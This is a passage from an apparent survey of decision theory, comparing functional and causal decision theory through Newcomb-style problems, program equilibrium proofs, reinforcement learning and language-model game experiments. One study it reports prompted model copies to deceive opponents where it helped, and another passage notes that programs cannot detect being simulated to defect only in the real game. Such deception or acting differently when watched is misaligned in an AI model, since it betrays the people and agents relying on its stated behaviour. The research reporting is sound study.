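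MacAskill adds that a tiny change in the world can therefore abruptly change FDT's advice. Suppose we gradually replace the predictor's model of the agent with a list of statistical signs. At some point, it seems, the predictor stops computing the agent's function and the agent should start taking both boxes, though the predictor is as accurate as before. A defender can answer that CDT's advice also changes abruptly. A small physical change can determine whether the boxes have a mechanism that lets the choice affect their contents, and CDT's advice changes with it even if the correlation between choice and contents stays the same. Sudden changes in advice are therefore not unique to FDT, but causal theorists can usually say what the physical difference is, while FDT's boundary between modelling an agent and merely correlating with it is much less clear.

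### Advice that seems insane

Other objections accept FDT's counterfactuals but attack its advice. MacAskill objects that FDT sometimes recommends an act when another is certain to be better, as when the agent can see the million in its transparent box. Schwarz imagines a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts very well but not perfectly, and the victim is sure that nothing like this will happen to him again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

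Schwarz's strangest case is about having children. A man knows that children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would quite possibly not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. Schwarz thinks that followers of FDT in this situation have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

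A reader of his post replied that the cases in which FDT does worse are impossible if the predictions are perfect. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens somebody who would refuse. The story about the father is also impossible if every ancestor was certain to follow FDT and face the same choice, because each generation's misery is explained by the one before and there is no first generation. If the predictions are imperfect, the reader added, the cases in which refusing leaves the agent worse off become rare, and followers of FDT do better on average.

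Schwarz answered that he had meant the imperfect versions, so his cases are possible. He agreed that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare how agents do in a given decision problem, however they came to be in it. CDT agents usually do better by that test, because the blackmailed agent pays $1 to save itself and the agent facing two full boxes gets the extra $1,000. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better, and wrote that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

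The distinction between the best act and the best disposition may explain why each side finds the other's answer absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that distinction because they think a person should act as she would have committed herself to act.

### Supposing a different program

Schwarz didn't see why FDT needed an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses act *a* in this problem, which isn't contradictory because some possible agents do choose *a*.

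Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor studied the function the agent actually has. If we imagine only that the agent now uses another function, the prediction doesn't change. To change it, we must also imagine that everyone who studied the old function predicted as if it had behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

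This argument works only if the agent changed its function after the prediction. Under a proposal called policy-dependent source code, the supposed difference comes before the prediction. Suppose a program reads that its code is A, takes both boxes, and later confirms by running A that A could do nothing else. Asking what would have happened if it had taken one box means asking about an agent with a different policy. A program has only one policy, so that agent would have had different code, say B, and would have read B instead of A. The predictor would also have read B and filled the box, and nothing in this account is contradictory.

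The drawback is that, under this proposal, what an agent reads before acting depends on how it will act afterwards, so supposing a different algorithm also means supposing a different past. If the code had been B, the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Supporters also admit that the proposal doesn't settle which program to imagine instead, because countless programs would have taken one box. In most problems the choice among them makes no difference, but sometimes it does, and the proposal has no general rule for making it.

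Suppose an agent has learned from long experience that turning left gives a reward of 10 and turning right gives 5. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine having a program that turns right despite the same experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be very different from ours, and turning right might give 100 there. The agent would then turn right because of rewards in a world it doesn't live in. A defender of the proposal can reply that it is even stranger to suppose that a program built to maximise its reward turned right, knowing that this gives less. If the agent did turn right, we should conclude that it isn't a maximiser. That seems true as an inference from evidence, but it makes the agent's choice a sign of what kind of agent it is, much as smoking is a sign of the lesion.

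A natural way to limit the damage is to imagine the smallest possible change, a program identical to A except for one added instruction to take one box in this situation. This keeps the imagined world close to ours, but it exposes the agent to a version of Troll Bridge, Demski's problem about a troll who blows up a bridge under anyone who crosses for a dumb reason. A program that crosses only because somebody inserted an instruction to cross arguably has a very dumb reason, so an agent that imagines crossing because of such an instruction may expect the explosion and not cross.

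### Doing without facts about what would have happened

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there is only the act the agent performs and its uncertainty beforehand. While it is still uncertain, the agent can consider what follows from each possible act and choose accordingly. Slepnev's proof-searching agent fits this description. Its options exist only relative to what it hasn't yet worked out, so it doesn't need impossible worlds.

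The agent can compare its options this way only until it knows what it did. After that, "if I had taken one box" has a false condition, and in the logic the agent was using, every conclusion follows from a false condition. An observer with enough computing power to run the program has this problem from the beginning. One observer may therefore be able to compare the agent's options while another can't, because the second knows more. A theory of rational choice is supposed, among other things, to help us judge whether somebody else's decision was good, and this difference between observers makes that hard.

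Nonrealism is also vulnerable to spurious proofs, and the chicken rule that protects against them brings back the Troll Bridge problem. A nonrealist could instead treat conditional probability as basic, not as the ratio of two ordinary probabilities. A proof that the agent won't cross the bridge would then leave open what to expect if it did. This is promising, but the nonrealist would have to explain, without appealing to facts about what would happen, what makes some of these conditional probabilities better than others.

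The two proposals also differ over counterfactual mugging. A nonrealist agent that has updated on tails refuses to pay. Policy-dependent source code fits naturally with choosing a whole policy and can favour paying. As with other updateless theories, it is unclear how much mathematics the agent should know when it compares policies, because it needs some to work out which programs have which policies.

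### The past, the laws or neither

Causal theorists face a similar problem if the world is deterministic. The laws of nature and the past correspond to a program and its input, and the agent's choice corresponds to the output. *Decision-making under determinism* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to raise an arm. She has no causal control over the past or the laws, so she should hold both fixed when she compares her options. But together they settle what she will do. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) explains that, on standard theories of counterfactuals, if the agent had chosen differently, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different.

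The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a bet. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that the world is deterministic and that she is nevertheless free to choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world causes her to take Bet 2 now. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends Bet 1 if yesterday's state is beyond her control. She could win Bet 1's $10 only if the past caused her to take Bet 2 and she took Bet 1 anyway. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* describes this family of objections as the worry that CDT might advise people to bet on the impossible.

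Schwarz isn't persuaded by the bet on the past. The claim that the past will cause Suzie to take Bet 2 implies that she will take it, so it is partly about her present act, and its truth isn't clearly outside her causal control. If she can causally control it, a causal theorist may recommend Bet 2 without giving up anything. Schwarz does share Ahmed's intuition about a similar bet on the laws of nature, where this reply is harder to make.

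In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) turns the difficulty into a dilemma with two questions. The first is whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, must say "yes" when asked whether it is true. The second is whether someone must take both boxes when, as in Newcomb's problem, taking both causally dominates taking one. A causal decision theorist would like to answer "yes" to both questions.

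It is easy to see how holding the past fixed causes trouble with the first question. Suppose that if she did anything the theory rules out, the theory would be false. Her answer would then be true or false as follows:

| | If she says "yes" | If she says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true and determines that she says "yes" | True | True, because saying "no" would break the theory's laws |
| The theory is true and determines that she says "no" | False, because saying "yes" would break the theory's laws | False |
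| The theory is false | False | True |

Saying "no" is never worse than saying "yes", and it is better if the theory is false. So she should deny the theory even if she is 99% confident in it, which is absurd.

Holding the laws fixed solves this problem but changes the answer to the second question. If she had chosen differently under the same laws, the past would have been different. A predictor who relied on that past might then have predicted differently, so if she had taken only one box, it might have been full. Two-boxing would then no longer dominate. If the causal theorist holds both the past and the laws fixed, the act she doesn't perform becomes impossible, and she needs a theory of impossible suppositions, just as a follower of FDT does.

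In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), the philosopher Melissa Fusco defends CDT against Elga's proof. She treats deterministic laws as predictors, like the being in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't change what such a law implies about her, but she can learn about it from what she is inclined to do. Fusco also relies on decision dependence, which means that an agent's estimate of her options can shift as she becomes more confident about which one she will choose, as it does in Death in Damascus. Elga's proof assumes that the causal theorist starts from the same probabilities in both problems and then supposes each act subjunctively, asking what would happen if she did it. Fusco denies that the causal theorist has to do this, because some of the change in her probabilities can come from evidence about her own choice.

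This is a reasonable defence of CDT, and it shows that Elga's argument depends on how the agent uses her beliefs to evaluate each option. But it gives evidence about her own choice a larger role than the simple picture of CDT allows, in which she needs only her beliefs about what causes what. It doesn't provide a general method for deciding what a deterministic program would have done otherwise.

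### Is the right dependence a matter of fact, convention or preference?

For Lewis, causation determines what depends on a choice, and an agent's dependency hypotheses are beliefs about causal facts. Yudkowsky and Soares also include logical and mathematical dependence. On both views, an agent can be wrong about what depends on its choice, however sincerely it cares about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether abstract functions exist, so the dependence they describe might turn out to be a relation between physical systems.

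Another possibility is that convention settles at least part of the matter. To ask what would have happened if a vase hadn't broken, we have to imagine the world without the breakage and decide what else to remove. Different choices can give different answers, and perhaps only the habits of the people asking decide between them. A machine's designer can then choose whichever method works best. One objection is that all words get their meanings from convention, yet "the box is full" is still true or false whatever people have agreed to. Convention may determine which question we are asking about the box without determining the answer.

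Schwarz points out that if the opaque box is empty, it is natural in English to say that the agent would get nothing if she took it alone. He accepts that on another reading she would get a million, but he advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about ordinary conditionals and say openly that FDT evaluates acts by a different supposition. It has to use a different one in the blackmail case, because the agent judges refusal mainly by scenarios in which nobody blackmails it and so it never gets to refuse.

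The mathematics of preference doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares quote James Joyce as saying that decision theories agree about how to value prospects but disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". They claim that Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, covers both FDT and CDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities under each supposition and FDT's suppositions are impossible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, two agents with identical preferences can satisfy the theorem and still disagree about what depends on their choices.

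Preferences can sometimes do the work of an unusual theory of dependence. In Schwarz's version of the twin dilemma, two prisoners get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Now suppose that a prisoner who follows CDT cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. These are the total years in prison:

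| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 10 |
| Confess | 10 | 10 |

Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so she stays silent without supposing that her choice affects her clone's. In the same way, a proud victim who would rather be ruined than pay will refuse a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. To build an agent that succeeds in our world, Schwarz would give it CDT and some concern for others rather than FDT. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem hardly ever comes up.

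The claim that the agent's preferences also determine what depends on what goes a step further. If they did, an agent could adopt the diagram it liked best, perhaps one on which the opaque box is full whenever it takes both. It would take both boxes, expecting $1,001,000, and nearly always find $1,000. Its own results would show that the diagram was wrong. The same test doesn't decide between CDT and FDT. Their followers can agree exactly about how much money each kind of agent will find in the boxes and still disagree about what would have happened to an agent that chose otherwise.

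## Up to 2026: agents whose program or policy others can see

One program can predict another by reading its source code, which is easier to believe in than Newcomb's predictor. When others read an agent's program before they act, facts about the program affect what the agent gets. Causal theorists can accept this if someone chooses the program before the others read it, because the others' reactions are then effects of that choice.

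### Program equilibrium

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this setting its standard form in 2004. Each player in a game submits a program, which receives the other players' source code and returns an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz generalised this result. According to his theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based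 Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach with independent strategies, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold her to.

CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make both programs defect, and so would writing one in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of them all in advance. CliqueBot also makes the game unfair in the sense used for decision problems, because two programs that always act alike can get different payoffs from it if their source code differs.

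### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

What two FairBots do to each other is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. Critch has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try the question without a hint, and all got it wrong at first. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, by which arithmetic proves a statement P whenever it proves "if P is provable, then P". Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

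1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs' code, so arithmetic can prove that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
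6. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

This same theorem led a program to take $5 instead of $10. It helps here because FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other program will. By a parallel argument, two programs that defect whenever they can prove that the other defects would both defect.

The two FairBots can be written in different languages and even use formal systems that contradict each other, if the systems share enough arithmetic for the argument. But FairBot, like a predictor that relies on proofs, responds to what it can prove about another program, not just to how that program acts.

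FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and other PrudentBots pass. PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for this test, with an axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Without the axiom, it couldn't rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and so couldn't show that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

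PrudentBot's decision therefore depends on what its opponent would do in a hypothetical game. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that a program of this type needs some such test, because if it considers only how its opponent treats it, it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through every proof. Critch considers a version of FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is tiny, the bot finds no proof and defects. Even if *k* is large, the original argument shows only that a proof exists, not that it fits within *k* characters.

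Critch filled this gap with a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Suppose arithmetic proves that, for every *k*, if the statement p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*) is true. As long as f grows fast enough, arithmetic also proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. If p(*k*) is the statement that FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy, then the two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. The result extends to programs that are not copies, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof of the other's cooperation and searches through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

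He concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for such programs. A program returns "cooperate" only after its opponent has read its code and responded, so the output comes too late to cause the benefit. The designer's earlier choice of FairBot did cause it, so CDT can still advise on which program to submit. But a program that uses CDT to choose its output will still defect, and any opponent that reads its code can see this.

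### Running the opponent

Proofs may be impossible to find if the opponent is something like a large neural network. Running the opponent to see what it does would be simpler, but two programs that try this on each other will never stop simulating.

Caspar Oesterheld found a way round this in 2019 with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations within simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates immediately, and every program in the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average.

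An opponent that always defects against this program earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 when ε is 5%. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but an opponent does better by cooperating, which earns 2.

The method fails with three players. Each program then has two opponents to simulate, so at 5% each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues show that simulating one randomly chosen opponent isn't always enough. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, she gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes her. Punishment leaves her with less than 6 only if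 player 3 defects as well, in which case she gets 5. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees her defect, he can't tell whether she defected first or was punishing player 3.

Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats that count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs with numbers removed from the start of the sequence, then responds to the whole history of play, which lets player 1 see who defected first. The process ends because removing numbers puts the simulated programs at earlier positions. A program can't detect that it is being simulated, so it can't cooperate only in simulations and defect in the real game.

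With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that are better for each player than the worst the others could impose. Without them, the programs can still cooperate fully in the three-player example and reach many outcomes that Oesterheld's original program can't. But Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs without shared random numbers can't reach all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which payoffs they can reach is still an open question.

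### Learning when the world responds to the policy

People can learn how an agent behaves without reading its code. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The drop in accidents on careful days may well outweigh the extra travel time. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers start cutting in front of them, and careful driving works less well.

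*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models such cases by letting rewards depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probability it assigns to each action, as well as on the action it takes. Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and experiment less often over time.

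In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent takes one box, and fills the box with that probability. The average rewards are:

One box: 10*p*

Two boxes: 10*p* + 5

The policy as a whole earns 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is always to take one box, for a reward of 10. But at any given *p*, taking two boxes gives the learner 5 more than taking one, so it learns to take both and ends up with 5.

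Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given the policy itself. This may not apply to a learner that stops experimenting too early. It might settle on one box because it never finds out that two boxes pay more.

This doesn't show that experience favours CDT, because in the usual version of the problem the predictor foresees the act itself and not just its probability. A learner would then find a full box whenever it took one box and an empty box whenever it took two, and would learn to take one. Other researchers have found that learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions settle on the policy with the highest average reward. All these learners pursue the same reward, but whether they assign values to actions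 or policies affects what they learn about how reward depends on choice.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't converge to an even mixture, so it can't converge at all. Learners whose probabilities change smoothly with their estimates can converge to a mixture. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and simulated learners of this kind reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

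Even these smoother learners can fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an equal mixture, but a learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the learner's own probabilities, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners switched between actions in longer and longer cycles. The failure to converge is proved for the first problem but only conjectured for the second.

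*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that, after each action, runs the agent's program on the same history with every reward changed to zero. The agent gets +1 if the program would have acted the same way, and −1 if not. An agent that always takes the same action gets +1 every time. An agent that notices the pattern and starts ignoring its rewards may be penalised, because it would not have noticed the pattern if every reward had been zero. The reward depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, but as in PrudentBot's test, checking this only requires running a program on a different input.

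### Language models as players and judges

Large language models can read and write code, so researchers can now run games between visible programs instead of only proving theorems about them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked each model whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and disguised the class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

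Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages, and before writing a new program the model could read its opponent's last one. The prompt told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, although the model kept adapting its programs to what the opponent had done. When the results were used to model an evolving population, the non-deceptive and deceptive types were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

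This is good evidence that models can use facts about visible programs. We can't judge from it whether those are the right facts to use, because the prompts supplied the goals and the training data probably contained a lot of writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced code with short documents in ordinary English. One player reads the other's document, then either shares 60 units equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice the first player's document implied. Each of nine strategies played against every strategy, including itself. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1 on a scale that gives less weight to each additional unit. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed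 with 79 and 78 of Opus's 81 decisions.

When Mirror meets its copy, its rule allows both to share or both to take. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but here the language model acting as judge resolved the case as sharing, so the score depends partly on how the judge interprets the documents. Glass argues that the game rewards functional decision theory over causal decision theory (CDT), because taking scores higher in any single encounter if all the other decisions are held fixed. But CDT can recommend submitting Mirror, just as it can recommend submitting FairBot. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies took part.

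### Language models facing their own likeness

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the twin prisoner's dilemma. They gave nine models a single round of the game and a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. They ran each condition ten times. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

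A simple calculation accounts for much of this behaviour. Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise still cooperate, defecting is worth

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*,

which is less than 2 when *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues build a theory of equilibrium on this idea, but they say it describes behaviour and doesn't settle how an ideally rational agent should choose.

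The models were also poor at judging whether the score was relevant. In one test, the researchers told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on the other player's choice. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. So if an agent is willing to act on a fact about itself, that is only weak evidence that the fact is relevant to its decision.

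Other tests ask models directly about Newcomb-like problems. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. This trend could have causes unrelated to whether EDT is correct, because the models learned from human writing that includes much of the debate, and further training shaped their answers.

In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about the model, Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside some questions about attitudes, FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so most of these departures from EDT do not reflect a preference for FDT. In one of the 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. FDT recommends smoking there, and so does EDT if the agent already knows about its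 craving.

Another 16 of the model's partly non-EDT responses came from the attitude questions, which may not measure support for either theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice has written will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who thinks CDT is mistaken could easily say the same.
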